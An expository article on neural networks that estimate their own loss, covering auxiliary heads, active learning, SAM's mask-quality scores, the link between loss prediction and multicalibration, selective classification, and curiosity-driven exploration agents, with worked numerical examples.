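# Neural networks that predict their own errors and curiosity as a signal of what they do not know

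## Error, ignorance and noise in neural networks

Error prediction means training a neural network to estimate how wrong an output is before anyone has checked it against the truth. The estimate can come from a second output on the same network or from a separate network. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses for these estimates. They can show a user where to collect more training examples, where a model performs worse for some groups of people than for others, and when to ask an expert instead of relying on the model's answer.

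In programs that explore a world, a closely related estimate is called curiosity. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) note in *The Curious U* that curiosity in people is often described as "the desire to know". For programs, the word usually has a narrower meaning, a number that the program adds to its reward when its predictions fail or improve.

### Networks, loss and training

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it. Its units sit in layers: an input layer that holds the data (say, the brightness of each pixel in a photograph), an output layer that holds the answer, and hidden layers in between. Each unit contains one number, its activation. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, give the usual recipe. A unit takes the activations of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together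 with a further number called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

$$a_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + b_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A teaching example that sorts pictures of dogs, bears and humans has thirteen units, with 42 weights and 10 biases. Large language models have billions of weights and biases. The activations in the hidden layers are intermediate results that do not appear in the network's answer. Reading them requires access to the network itself, not just its inputs and outputs.

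A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class. If it is shown a photograph of a dog, it might return 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for bear and 0.1 for human, where the correct output is 1, 0, 0. The loss measures how wrong the output is on this one example. With squared error, it is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. Classifiers more often use the cross-entropy loss, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) defines in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. When there is a single correct class, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to that class. It is about 0.36 for a probability of 0.7 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

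Training lowers the loss by a method called gradient descent. The average loss over the training examples depends on the weights and biases, and calculus yields the gradient, the direction in which that average rises fastest. The training program takes a small step the other way:

$$(W,B)_{\text{new}} = (W,B)_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L$$

Here L is the average loss, and the learning rate η sets the step size. The program repeats this step many times, usually on small random batches of examples.

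A network can reach a low training loss by memorising its examples and still fail on new ones, which is why engineers hold back a separate test set (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). Memorisation is a particular problem for error prediction, because a network that has memorised its training set makes almost no errors there from which an error predictor could learn.

The last stage of a network, which turns hidden activations into an output, is called a head, and a network can have more than one. In the two-headed design that Valdenegro-Toro describes for predicting a continuous quantity, a shared trunk feeds both heads. One head predicts the quantity itself, μ, and the other predicts a variance, σ² (a different σ from the curve above). For a true value y, the loss on one example is

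$$\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

A large predicted variance shrinks the second term but raises the first. If the squared error on some kind of input is typically 4, the total is lowest when the second head outputs 4. That head therefore learns to predict the size of the error, even though nobody labelled any inputs as hard. An auxiliary head is an extra output like this one, trained on a side task. For error prediction, the side task is to predict the network's own loss, or just whether its answer will be right.

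### Agents and reward

A classifier gives its answer and stops. An agent acts, and its actions affect what it observes next. In the standard scheme, which Murphy (2024) lays out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent keeps an internal state, and a rule called its policy picks an action on the basis of that state. The environment responds with a new observation, the agent updates its state, and the cycle starts again. A reward function attaches a number to each action in each state, and training looks for the policy π with the largest expected sum of rewards:

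$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0\Big]$$

V is the value function: the total that a policy can expect from a starting state s₀.

Reward often represents an outside goal, such as points in a game. A curiosity reward is one the agent gives itself for surprise, novelty or learning, independent of any such goal. Many versions rely on a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, or which action led to what it observed. The agent receives the true observation one step later, and the world model's loss on it can serve as a measure of surprise.

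### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A network might answer yes-or-no questions by outputting a probability of "yes" and be scored by squared error. On one question, it outputs 0.9.

The loss is the error, which can be computed only once the answer is known. It will be 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no.

Error prediction means estimating a network's loss in advance. Gollakota and colleagues define a loss predictor as a function that takes some information about the input and the network's output and returns an estimate of the loss. They grade it by the average squared difference between this estimate and the loss the network then incurs. The information may be only the output probability, or it may also include the input and the hidden activations.

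Stated confidence is the 0.9 itself. It is the probability of an answer, not an amount of error, but it implies a forecast of the error. If "yes" is right nine times in ten, the expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, or p(1 − p) in general. This is the self-entropy estimate, the loss a predictor should expect if its own stated probabilities are right. It takes almost no computation, but it is only as good as those probabilities. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that an image classifier got wrong, one labelled "typewriter keyboard" with 83 per cent certainty and the other "stone wall" with 88 per cent. A separate error predictor is useful only if it does better than the self-entropy estimate on cases like these.

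Learning progress is the rate at which error falls with practice. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, measure it in successes instead of errors, for agents built on language models that choose which goals to practise. If $P_t(g)$ is the chance of success at goal g after t episodes, the progress to be had from k more is

$$LP^k(g) = P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g)$$

Since no one can observe the future term, most methods use past progress, $P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g)$, instead. An agent whose success rate has risen from 10 to 30 per cent has made progress of 0.2, while one whose rate has stayed at 30 per cent has made none, even though both are now equally competent.

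An agent's behaviour depends heavily on whether it is rewarded for its level of error or for a change in that error. *Subjective functions* (2025) credits earlier work by Oudeyer and colleagues with the idea that improvement is a better internal reward than current performance, because an agent that seeks current performance gets stuck wherever the world is highly unpredictable. Ten and colleagues give the standard example of a "noisy TV" that switches at random between black and white. A learner's competence at guessing the next colour stays middling, so a learner that seeks middling competence never leaves, while one that seeks progress finds none and moves on.

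People seem to behave more like the second learner. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, participants tended to keep sampling from an environment while their prediction errors were shrinking and to switch when progress slowed. The study computed expected progress as the current prediction error minus the expected future error.

### A coin and a Swahili word

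Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare guessing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili can do no better than 50 per cent on either. But the uncertainty about the word is ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), which more data or training could remove. A dictionary would show that it means head. The uncertainty about the toss is noise (aleatoric uncertainty), which remains however much anyone learns. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that no amount of watching a fair coin will help an observer predict the next toss with better than 50 per cent accuracy.

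With squared error, the four quantities come out as follows.

| Quantity | Next toss of a fair coin | Meaning of "kichwa" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error predicted beforehand | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error found afterwards | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected fall in error with study | 0 | 0.25 |

An error predictor that forecasts 0.25 in both cases is exactly right both times, but its forecast doesn't show which case is worth studying. Only the last row distinguishes them. So a system can predict its errors very well and still have no usable signal of what it does not know.

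Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of an agent's uncertainty may be irrelevant if it must answer at once, since a 50 per cent guess is equally likely to be right whatever the reason for the doubt. The source becomes important when the agent can delay its answer or gather information. Looking things up can help it translate a Swahili word but not predict a coin toss.

The uncertainty in that example is pure noise only because the coin is known to be fair. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) considers a coin that someone has just handed you. The toss is still noise, but you also don't know the coin's bias. A thousand flips would reduce that ignorance but leave the next toss as random as before. Most real inputs to a network involve both noise and ignorance, and Valdenegro-Toro gives an example of each. A classifier trained on pictures of a hundred dogs and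 one cat does badly on cats, and more pictures of cats would fix this. When human annotators disagree about what a picture shows, more pictures with the same disagreement in their labels will not help.

The border between ignorance and noise can also change with what the learner measures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman admit that the term "reducible" looks less clear on closer inspection. In their example, two classes of data points overlap when the learner sees a single measurement, so some points stay ambiguous however much data it has. Adding a second measurement separates the classes, which means the ambiguity was noise only relative to the first measurement. Similarly, a blurred photograph may remain ambiguous to a network however many blurred photographs it trains on, but a sharper picture of the same scene would resolve the ambiguity. Estimating how much of a network's uncertainty is ignorance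 and how much is noise requires special methods, all of which have to assume a fixed set of inputs.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with ten predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.7. If seven are correct, the model is calibrated at that level. If only four are correct, the model is overconfident, which Valdenegro-Toro considers worse than being underconfident because it gives a false sense of security. A fully calibrated model's accuracy matches its confidence at every level.

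The same ten predictions show how calibration affects error prediction. If the loss is the squared error on whether the chosen answer was right, a correct answer has a loss of 0.3² = 0.09 and a wrong one 0.7² = 0.49. The model's own estimate of its average loss, the self-entropy estimate, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The actual average is also 0.21 if seven answers are correct, but it rises to 0.33 if only four are. An error predictor that had seen enough cases of the second kind would learn to forecast 0.33, which is more accurate than the model's own estimate.

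Calibration does not require knowledge of the subject. A system that knows no Swahili can assign a probability of 0.5 to the first meaning offered for every word on a list, and it is perfectly calibrated if that meaning is correct for half the words. Accurate error prediction does not guarantee calibration either. Gollakota and colleagues point out that a predictor that always outputs 1/2 has a squared loss of exactly 1/4, whatever the labels are. Its self-entropy estimate of that loss is therefore always correct. But if nine in ten answers are "yes", the predictor is badly miscalibrated.

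### Signals about the system itself

This field often uses two terms from psychology and philosophy, metacognition and introspection. Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using the result to control them. Introspection is finding out about one's own current mental states from the inside, without having to infer them from behaviour that an onlooker could observe. Gaven and colleagues describe an agent's modelling of its own competence as "a form of metacognitive monitoring".

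Two questions determine whether an error or curiosity signal can be described as a network's prediction of its own errors or as a signal of what it does not know. The first is whether the signal tracks ignorance or error in general, which noise also contributes to. The second is whether the signal is about the network itself. An auxiliary head that predicts high error on blurred photographs may have learned only that such photographs are hard for almost any classifier.

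## Output heads that predict the network's own loss

The most direct way to make a network predict its errors is to attach an auxiliary head and train it to predict the main head's loss. This requires no extra labels, because the training program can compute the main head's loss on each example from the existing labels and use it as the auxiliary head's target.

One training step runs as follows. The shared layers turn an example into hidden activations h. From these, the main head computes an answer ŷ and the auxiliary head computes a predicted loss $\hat l$. The training program compares ŷ with the correct answer y to get the true loss l, and then compares $\hat l$ with l. Gradient descent lowers the sum

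$$L_{\text{main}}(\hat y, y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{pred}}(\hat l, l)$$

where λ sets how much the side task counts. After training, the auxiliary head can estimate losses on new examples, because it needs only h and not y. Designs differ mainly in how they compare the two losses and in whether the auxiliary head's gradient may alter the shared layers.

### Variance heads for regression

The two-headed design, which predicts a quantity μ and a variance σ², trains both heads with one loss, log σ² plus the squared error divided by σ². Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß (2026), in *Gaussian Neural Networks*, derive this loss by maximising the probability of the training data, assuming that true values scatter around μ in a bell curve with variance σ². If σ² is 1 everywhere, the loss is equivalent to squared error. When σ² varies, dividing by it gives examples with a larger predicted variance less influence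 on what the μ head learns.

Engineers usually read the predicted variance as a measure of noise. Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß dispute this, and a short calculation supports them. Suppose the true values for some kind of input have mean m and variance s². The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-\mu)^2] = s^2 + (m-\mu)^2$$

and the variance head does best by predicting the whole sum. If the noise variance is 4 and the main head is off by 3, the right output is 13. Of this, 4 is noise and 9 comes from a mistake that more data or training could remove. A variance head thus estimates total expected error, and subtracting the noise takes further methods. It also learns only from errors on training examples, where the main head's mistakes are usually smaller than on new data, so its estimates tend to be too low.

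### Choosing which images to label

Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, built a loss-predicting head that works with any task. They wanted to spend less on labels, which are expensive when, for example, a radiologist has to read every scan. In active learning, a program picks the examples that people should label next, and theirs picks those with the highest predicted loss.

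The "loss prediction module" reads activations from several depths of the main network. It averages each set of activations over the image, compresses the result to 128 numbers, joins these lists and maps them to a single number, the predicted loss. Making the module deeper or wider changed little.

Training it on the squared difference between predicted and true loss failed. The true losses shrink as the main network improves, and the module adapted to this overall fall instead of learning which images were harder than others. Yoo and Kweon therefore compared images in pairs:

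$$L_{\text{pred}} = \max\big(0,\; -s\,(\hat l_i - \hat l_j) + \xi\big), \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } l_i > l_j\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the margin ξ set to 1, the penalty is zero if the module's output for the harder image is at least 1 higher than its output for the easier one. If it outputs 1.2 for the harder image and 0.9 for the easier one, the penalty is 0.7. The penalty uses only the order of the true losses, so the module learns to rank images rather than estimate their losses on the real scale. The ranking is enough for choosing which images to label, but a user can't learn from it how wrong an answer is likely to be.

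The experiments started with 1,000 randomly chosen labelled images. In each cycle, Yoo and Kweon trained the network and its module, ranked unlabelled images by predicted loss, and added labels for the top 1,000. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they ranked only a random subset of 10,000 each time, because the top images from a very large pool tend to resemble one another. They let the module's gradient also change the shared layers for the first 120 of 200 passes through the data, then blocked it from reaching those layers.

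They compared the module with random choice, with a "core-set" method that picks a varied sample, and with choice by entropy, a measure of how spread out the network's stated probabilities are. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, entropy is the self-entropy estimate. The scores after the last cycle, in per cent, were:

| Task | Random | Core-set | Entropy | Loss module | Pairs the module ranked correctly |
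|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 87.64 | 90.10 | 90.59 | 91.01 | about 91 |
| Detecting objects | 71.17 | 71.71 | 72.22 | 73.38 | about 70 |
| Locating body parts | 78.62 | 79.85 | 78.99 | 80.46 | about 75 |

The module came first in all three tasks, but it beat entropy by only 0.42 points in classification. It won by 1.47 points in locating body parts, where the network outputs maps of likely positions and Yoo and Kweon had to improvise an entropy measure from them. On that task, predicted loss had a correlation of 0.68 with true loss, against 0.45 for entropy. So the module helped most where the main network had no good error estimate of its own, even though it ranked pairs less accurately there than in classification. Yoo and Kweon list this lower accuracy as a limitation, along with the module not accounting for variety among the chosen images.

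Later designs differ in whether training the loss predictor changes the shared layers. *Loss-based Sequential Learning for Active Domain Adaptation* (2022) keeps the ranking loss but lets the loss predictor's gradient flow into the shared features, so that they adapt to loss in a new kind of data. In *FoMo-X*, Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues (2026) instead freeze a network that detects outliers in tables of data and train small heads on its activations, which guarantees that the network's original outputs stay the same. One head predicts how much the detector's output would vary over repeated runs with randomly chosen units switched off. Those runs are a standard but slow way to estimate ignorance, and the head replaces them with a single pass.

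### A head that scores its own masks

The best-known auxiliary head of this kind is in Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), introduced in *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023). Given a photograph and a prompt such as a click, SAM outputs a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to one object. The usual measure of a mask's quality is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the mask and the true object share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. A perfect mask has an IoU of 1.

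A click can be ambiguous, since a point on a shirt may refer to the shirt or to the person wearing it. SAM therefore produces three masks, and an auxiliary head predicts the IoU of each so the model can rank them. Mintun and colleagues trained this head on the squared difference between predicted and true IoU, and added this loss to the mask loss with a weight of 1. *Mask Scoring R-CNN* (2019) had already used a head to predict a mask's IoU, and combined the prediction with the network's classification score.

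Mintun and colleagues also used SAM's predictions to filter a dataset. They prompted the model with a grid of 32 × 32 points on each of 11 million images. They kept a mask only if its predicted IoU was above 88 per cent and it barely changed when they moved the cut-off between object and background. This yielded 1.1 billion masks without human labelling, although professional annotators had judged mask quality when the team set the thresholds. If the head overrates some kind of bad mask, the filter will let many of them into the dataset.

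Later work found the scores useful but imperfect. *SAM 2* (2024) switched the head's loss to absolute error and trained the head on all the candidate masks, so that it would better learn when a mask might be bad. *SAMRefiner* (2025) found that picking the mask with the highest predicted IoU still gives worse results than picking the one with the highest true IoU, because the head had not been trained specifically on the objects being segmented. To address this, it uses a pairwise ranking loss much like Yoo and Kweon's.

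De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Queries Knew More Than We Thought*, found only a weak relation between the built-in score and true IoU in SAM 3, a later version of SAM, and in Mask2Former, a separate segmentation network. They trace this to a score head that learns whether an object is present rather than which of several masks fits it best. They left the networks unchanged and trained a small selector on their outputs. The selector replaces or adds to the default result only when the expected gain passes a threshold set on separate images. For SAM 3, the average IoU over eight domains rose by 9.4 points. For Mask2Former on the ADE20k dataset, the benchmark score rose from 56.2 to 63.6 per cent, where a perfect choice among the existing masks would have reached 69.8. The gain for a third system on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset was only 0.01 points. In the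 cases with large gains, the networks' outputs contained information about mask quality that the built-in score did not capture.

### The loss a classifier expects

Unlike a segmentation network, which has no built-in estimate of its own IoU, a classifier already has an estimate of its loss, called the self-entropy estimate. Gollakota and colleagues worked out when a loss predictor can improve on that estimate.

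Their theory covers yes-or-no questions, with y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no, and losses that are "proper". A loss is proper if a predictor minimises its expected loss by outputting the true probability. Squared error and cross-entropy both qualify. For any proper loss, let H(v) be the expected loss of a predictor that outputs v when v really is the probability of a yes. This is the self-entropy estimate. The loss on a single example is then

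$$\ell(y,v) = H(v) + (y-v)\,H'(v)$$

where H′ is the slope of H. The formula follows from the fact that y takes only two values. The loss can be written as ℓ(0,v) plus y times the difference ℓ(1,v) − ℓ(0,v). Its expected value H(v) is the same expression with v in place of y, so subtracting one from the other leaves (y − v) times that difference. Properness ensures that the difference equals the slope H′(v). For squared error, H(v) = v(1 − v) and H′(v) = 1 − 2v, and substituting these gives (1 − v)² for a yes and v² for a no, as it should.

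The term (y − v)H′(v) is the error of the self-entropy estimate. Since H′(v) depends only on the output v, the only unknown is y − v, the gap between the answer and the stated probability. A loss predictor can therefore beat the self-entropy estimate only by predicting something about the answer that the main output has missed.

### A worked example

Suppose a predictor outputs 0.8 for everyone in two groups of equal size. In group A the true rate of "yes" is 1.0, and in group B it is 0.6. The predictor is calibrated, because 80 per cent of all answers are "yes". With squared error, its self-entropy estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for everyone.

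The slope H′(0.8) is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the true expected losses are

$$\text{A: } 0.16 + (1.0-0.8)(-0.6) = 0.04 \qquad \text{B: } 0.16 + (0.6-0.8)(-0.6) = 0.28$$

These average 0.16, so the self-entropy estimate is correct overall and wrong for each group. An auxiliary head that can tell the groups apart will learn to output 0.04 and 0.28. Solving the same equation for the true rate p* gives

$$p^* = p + \frac{\hat l - H(p)}{H'(p)}$$

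For group A this is 0.8 + (−0.12)/(−0.6) = 1.0, and for group B it is 0.8 + 0.12/(−0.6) = 0.6. The head's loss estimates therefore give the exact correction to the main output, which reduces the average squared loss from 0.16 to 0.12.

In this example, the loss-prediction head has learned that the two groups have different rates of "yes". This is a fact about the groups, and a better main head would have learned it too. The improved error prediction required no information about the network's workings.

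### Better loss prediction means a multicalibration failure

Ordinary calibration averages over everyone who receives the same stated probability, which is why the predictor in the example passes. Multicalibration, a standard from research on fairness, requires the probabilities to be right within many groups as well. To check it, an auditor uses a collection C of weighting functions c, each of which assigns every example a number between −1 and 1. The multicalibration error is the largest average gap that any of them exposes:

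$$\text{MCE}(C,p) = \max_{c\in C}\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)\,c\big]\Big|$$

A function that is 1 on group A and 0 on group B gives ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, so it exposes the failure.

Gollakota and colleagues define the advantage of a loss predictor as the mean squared error of the self-entropy estimate minus that of the loss predictor. In the example, it is 0.12² = 0.0144. For a family F of loss predictors, they prove that

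$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{F}\,\text{adv} \;\le\; \text{MCE}(C,p) \;\le\; \sqrt{\max_{F'}\,\text{adv}}$$

For each loss predictor f in F, C contains the weighting function (f − H(p)) H′(p). F′ is F enlarged with blends of its members and the self-entropy estimate. If F contains only the head from the example, the three quantities are 0.0072, 0.0144 and 0.12.

The inequality on the left means that a good loss predictor is evidence of a calibration failure. A new estimate can have a smaller squared error than an old one only if the change between them correlates with the old estimate's errors. The errors of the self-entropy estimate are (y − p)H′(p), so the difference between the head's output and the self-entropy estimate, multiplied by H′(p), gives a weighting function that correlates with y − p, which is the calibration failure.

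The inequality on the right goes the other way, from correlation to advantage. If an auditor finds an adjustment δ, between −1 and 1, whose correlation with those errors is β, then adding βδ to the self-entropy estimate lowers its squared error by at least 2β² − β² = β². A correlation of 0.1 therefore guarantees an advantage of only 0.01.

What a loss predictor can find depends on what it sees, and Gollakota and colleagues arrange the possibilities in a hierarchy:

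| Information available to the loss predictor | What an advantage reveals |
|---|---|
| Output probability only | Ordinary calibration failure |
| Output probability and input | Multicalibration failure |
| The same, plus the network's hidden activations | Failure in groups that the activations help to pick out |
| The same, plus features from outside the network | Failure in groups that the outside features help to pick out |

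In the example, a loss predictor that receives only the output gets 0.8 for both groups, so it cannot improve on 0.16. Auxiliary heads are in the third row because they read the network's internal activations. A sufficiently powerful loss predictor could recompute these activations from the input, so their benefit is that a small head can make predictions that would otherwise require a large one. Outside features can add information that the input lacks.

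The theorem implies that when a two-headed classifier finishes training, either the auxiliary head improves little on the self-entropy estimate, or the main head's probabilities contain errors that the auxiliary head's predictions reveal. A large improvement over self-entropy is therefore evidence that the main output could be made better. Yoo and Kweon found only a small gain over entropy in classification, which is consistent with this, although the accuracy of a retrained network measures advantage only indirectly.

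The result extends to classifiers that output a label without a probability, under the mild condition that no fixed relabelling, such as changing every "cat" to "dog", would lower the classifier's loss.

### Blind spots

A useless auxiliary head does not imply a good main head. Where H′(p) = 0, the loss is the same whatever the outcome. For squared error this happens at p = 0.5, so a predictor that always outputs 0.5 has a correct self-entropy estimate however bad its calibration. No head can improve on that estimate, even if one group has a true rate of 0.9 and another 0.1. The problem is almost as bad near 0.5. At p = 0.55 the slope is −0.1, so an error of 0.2 in the probability changes the expected loss by only 0.02.

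A strictly proper loss, which only the true probability minimises, has one blind spot. Gollakota and colleagues suggest auditing a predictor with several such losses whose blind spots are at different probabilities.

### Tests on bank customers

Gollakota and colleagues tested the theory on two public datasets, one on credit card defaults and one on bank marketing. They divided the customers into 13 overlapping subgroups in the first and 15 in the second, using features such as occupation, education and gender. They trained six types of base predictor: naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and a small neural network. For each, they trained four types of loss predictor, all of which received the input and the base predictor's output probability. They measured multicalibration error as the calibration error in the worst subgroup.

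All four types of loss predictor had a larger advantage over base predictors with a larger multicalibration error. For the poorly calibrated base predictors (naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees), the advantage was also larger in the subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and the neural network, it was negligible in every subgroup. The poor calibration of decision trees was somewhat surprising, because the researchers had listed them among the methods that tend to be well calibrated without correction.

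These results agree with the theorem, but the test was limited. It used tables of customer data, and none of the loss predictors read a network's hidden activations.

### Reasons to keep the extra head

Gollakota and colleagues suggest that the auxiliary head may still help during training, by finding complicated regions where the main head's probabilities are inaccurate. They compare this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network improves in response to the second's successes until, ideally, the second can no longer tell the difference. Similarly, an auxiliary head could be useful throughout training but offer no advantage by the end.

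An error-predicting head is also useful in tasks such as segmentation, where the main output may not come with an estimate of its own error. The head in SAM provides an estimate that could not be obtained from the entropy of the main output.

A loss predictor may also have information that the main network never received. Gollakota and colleagues imagine a hospital that screens X-rays with a purchased model. The hospital may be unable to retrain the model, but it has doctors' notes and patients' medical histories. A loss predictor that uses these records could identify patients for whom the model is unreliable, even if the model makes the best possible use of the X-rays.

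Loss prediction is also a convenient way to audit a classifier. An engineer can fit an ordinary regression to the classifier's losses and check whether it beats the self-entropy estimate. If it does not, the self-entropy estimate is more convenient because it can be computed for any proper loss without extra training, whereas a separate loss predictor must be trained for each one. Gollakota and colleagues give an algorithm for training a single predictor whose self-entropy estimates perform nearly as well as the best loss predictor in a chosen family, across an infinite class of smooth proper losses.

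### Classifiers that may abstain

A selective classifier answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare such classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any of its wrong ones. If a classifier is right on 80 per cent of inputs, the ideal version makes no mistakes up to 80 per cent coverage. At 90 per cent coverage, its accuracy is 0.8/0.9, or about 89 per cent.

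Real classifiers do worse, and Rabanser and Papernot divide the shortfall into five parts: noise in the labels, a model too simple for the task, a poor ranking of the answers, chance variation in a finite test set, and practical problems such as a change in the data. Auxiliary heads affect the ranking. In the worked example, the predictor answers "yes" to everyone with the same confidence, so at 50 per cent coverage it accepts a random half of the cases and is right 80 per cent of the time. A head that predicts a loss of 0.04 for group A and 0.28 for the other group would accept only group A, with no mistakes.

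Standard calibration methods do little to improve the ranking. Many adjust the confidence scores without changing their order, so at any given coverage the classifier accepts the same inputs as before. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs by a constant before they are converted to probabilities, can reorder a few inputs when there are more than two classes. In tests on the image dataset CIFAR-100, it improved calibration but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most.

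Rabanser and Papernot use Gollakota's theorem to argue that the accuracy lost to poor ranking is at most √(2 × Adv), where Adv is the largest advantage that any loss predictor in a chosen family achieves. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They state this bound for every coverage, but their proof drops a factor that grows as coverage shrinks, and the bound can fail when a classifier answers few questions. Suppose a classifier is always right on 1 per cent of inputs and right 79.8 per cent of the time on the rest, and its confidence is always 0.8. At 1 per cent coverage, it loses 20 points of accuracy to poor ranking, while the bound is less than 3 points. The general connection still holds at moderate coverage. If no loss predictor of any kind has an advantage, the ranking cannot be improved.

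Their experiment is closer to a true auxiliary head than the tests on bank customers. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on 80 per cent of the training images. On the other 20 per cent, they trained a small network to use the classifier's 512 final hidden activations to predict whether the classifier's answer would be wrong. Using separate images avoids the problem that a classifier makes too few errors on examples it has memorised. They repeated this at every stage of training and recorded how the advantage had changed since the first pass through the data.

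On CIFAR-10, the advantage barely changed for any method. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably for an ordinary classifier, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed near its starting value for the averaged networks and for a classifier that learns during training when to abstain. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, only the averaged networks showed little growth. A flat curve shows only that the advantage did not grow after the first pass, though Rabanser and Papernot take it to mean that the classifier's own confidence already ranks its answers well. The rising curves are stronger evidence because they show that a small head extracted information from the classifier's activations about its errors that its confidence did not capture.

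Better ranking has limits when the labels are noisy. In a small test with Gemma 3, a language model from Google, Rabanser and Papernot measured the total shortfall over all coverages on multiple-choice exam questions. The shortfall was 0.107 on the full set, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest.

The shortfall grew when Rabanser and Papernot corrupted the test images more heavily, and it was also substantial on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Under these changes, the classifiers became confident about wrong answers, and abstaining no longer left them with the easy cases. An auxiliary head trained on the old data is not guaranteed to do better, because Gollakota's theorem compares loss prediction and calibration on a single distribution of examples.

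## Agents with a second network that predicts the first one's errors

An agent collects its own training examples, so it can use predicted error to decide which ones to collect next. Such agents usually pair a world model with a self-model, which here means a network trained to predict the world model's errors. Those errors change as the world model learns, so past errors become a poor guide for the self-model in predicting current ones.

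### Schmidhuber's confidence network

The arrangement is much older than deep learning. Early agents mostly trained their world models by acting at random. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, objected that this wastes time on parts of the world that the model already predicts well, and on parts where it is unlikely to improve. His alternative used four networks:

| Network | Input | What it learns to output |
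|---|---|---|
| World model | Observation and action | The next observation |
| Confidence network | The same observation and action | The size of the world model's error |
| Evaluator | Observation and action | The total reward to expect from then on |
| Controller | Observation | The action that the evaluator rates highest |

Schmidhuber lists several possible targets for the confidence network, including the world model's expected squared error and the probability that it is wrong. In his experiments, the world model output a single number, and the confidence network predicted the absolute difference between that number and the correct value. With a small learning rate, such a network's predictions settle near the average error for each input.

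In an earlier design, Schmidhuber had rewarded the controller for reaching situations with high error, which would leave an agent stuck in front of a noisy TV. The four-network system instead rewards a change in the confidence network's forecast:

$$r = o_C - \bar o_C$$

Here $o_C$ is the error forecast for an input, and $\bar o_C$ is the forecast for the same input after the confidence network has trained on the outcome. If the forecast drops from 0.60 to 0.55, the controller's reward is 0.05. For a fair coin, the forecast soon stops changing and the reward averages zero. When the world model does worse than forecast, the forecast rises and the reward is negative, which has the awkward effect of penalizing the controller for revealing that the model is bad at something.

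Schmidhuber tested the system in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, whose reactions to the agent were partly random and partly deterministic. The world model's squared error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search, the only method used for comparison. The experiment shows that directed exploration can speed up learning, but not whether another sensible rule for choosing where to go would have worked as well as the confidence network.

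### Thrun and Möller's competence network

Thrun and Möller, in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, wanted a method for continuous states and actions, where a program cannot keep a separate tally for every case. Their competence network takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. It is trained to match the prediction error that the model network has just made, so despite its name, a high output means a high expected error.

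The model may have become less accurate in places that the robot has not visited for a while, either because later training overwrote what it had learned or because the world changed, and recent errors give little information about this. Thrun and Möller therefore added a second training step, in which the program draws five random state-action pairs at each time step and moves the network's output for them slightly towards 1, the largest possible error. The predicted error gradually rises for places the robot doesn't visit, so the output combines a prediction of error with a crude measure of novelty. If the programmer scales down the real errors, novelty dominates, and the robot tends to go to rarely visited places rather than places where the model has done badly.

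The robot picks an action by gradient descent, adjusting the action instead of the weights, to minimise

$$E = (1-\Gamma)\,E_{\text{explore}} + \Gamma\,E_{\text{exploit}}$$

The exploit term is the squared distance between the predicted next state and the goal, and the explore term is 1 minus the competence network's output. Another rule pushes Γ close to 0 or 1, so the robot does not stand still when the goal and the unexplored region lie in opposite directions.

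In the test, a simulated robot had to cross a room with one obstacle and two equally good routes around it. These are averages over 20 repetitions, with the remaining error as a share of its starting value:

| Method | Runs | Crashes | Routes found | Remaining model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 10,000 | 9,993 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Goal-seeking only | 15,000 | 11,000 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Competence network with switching | 15,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 0.4% |

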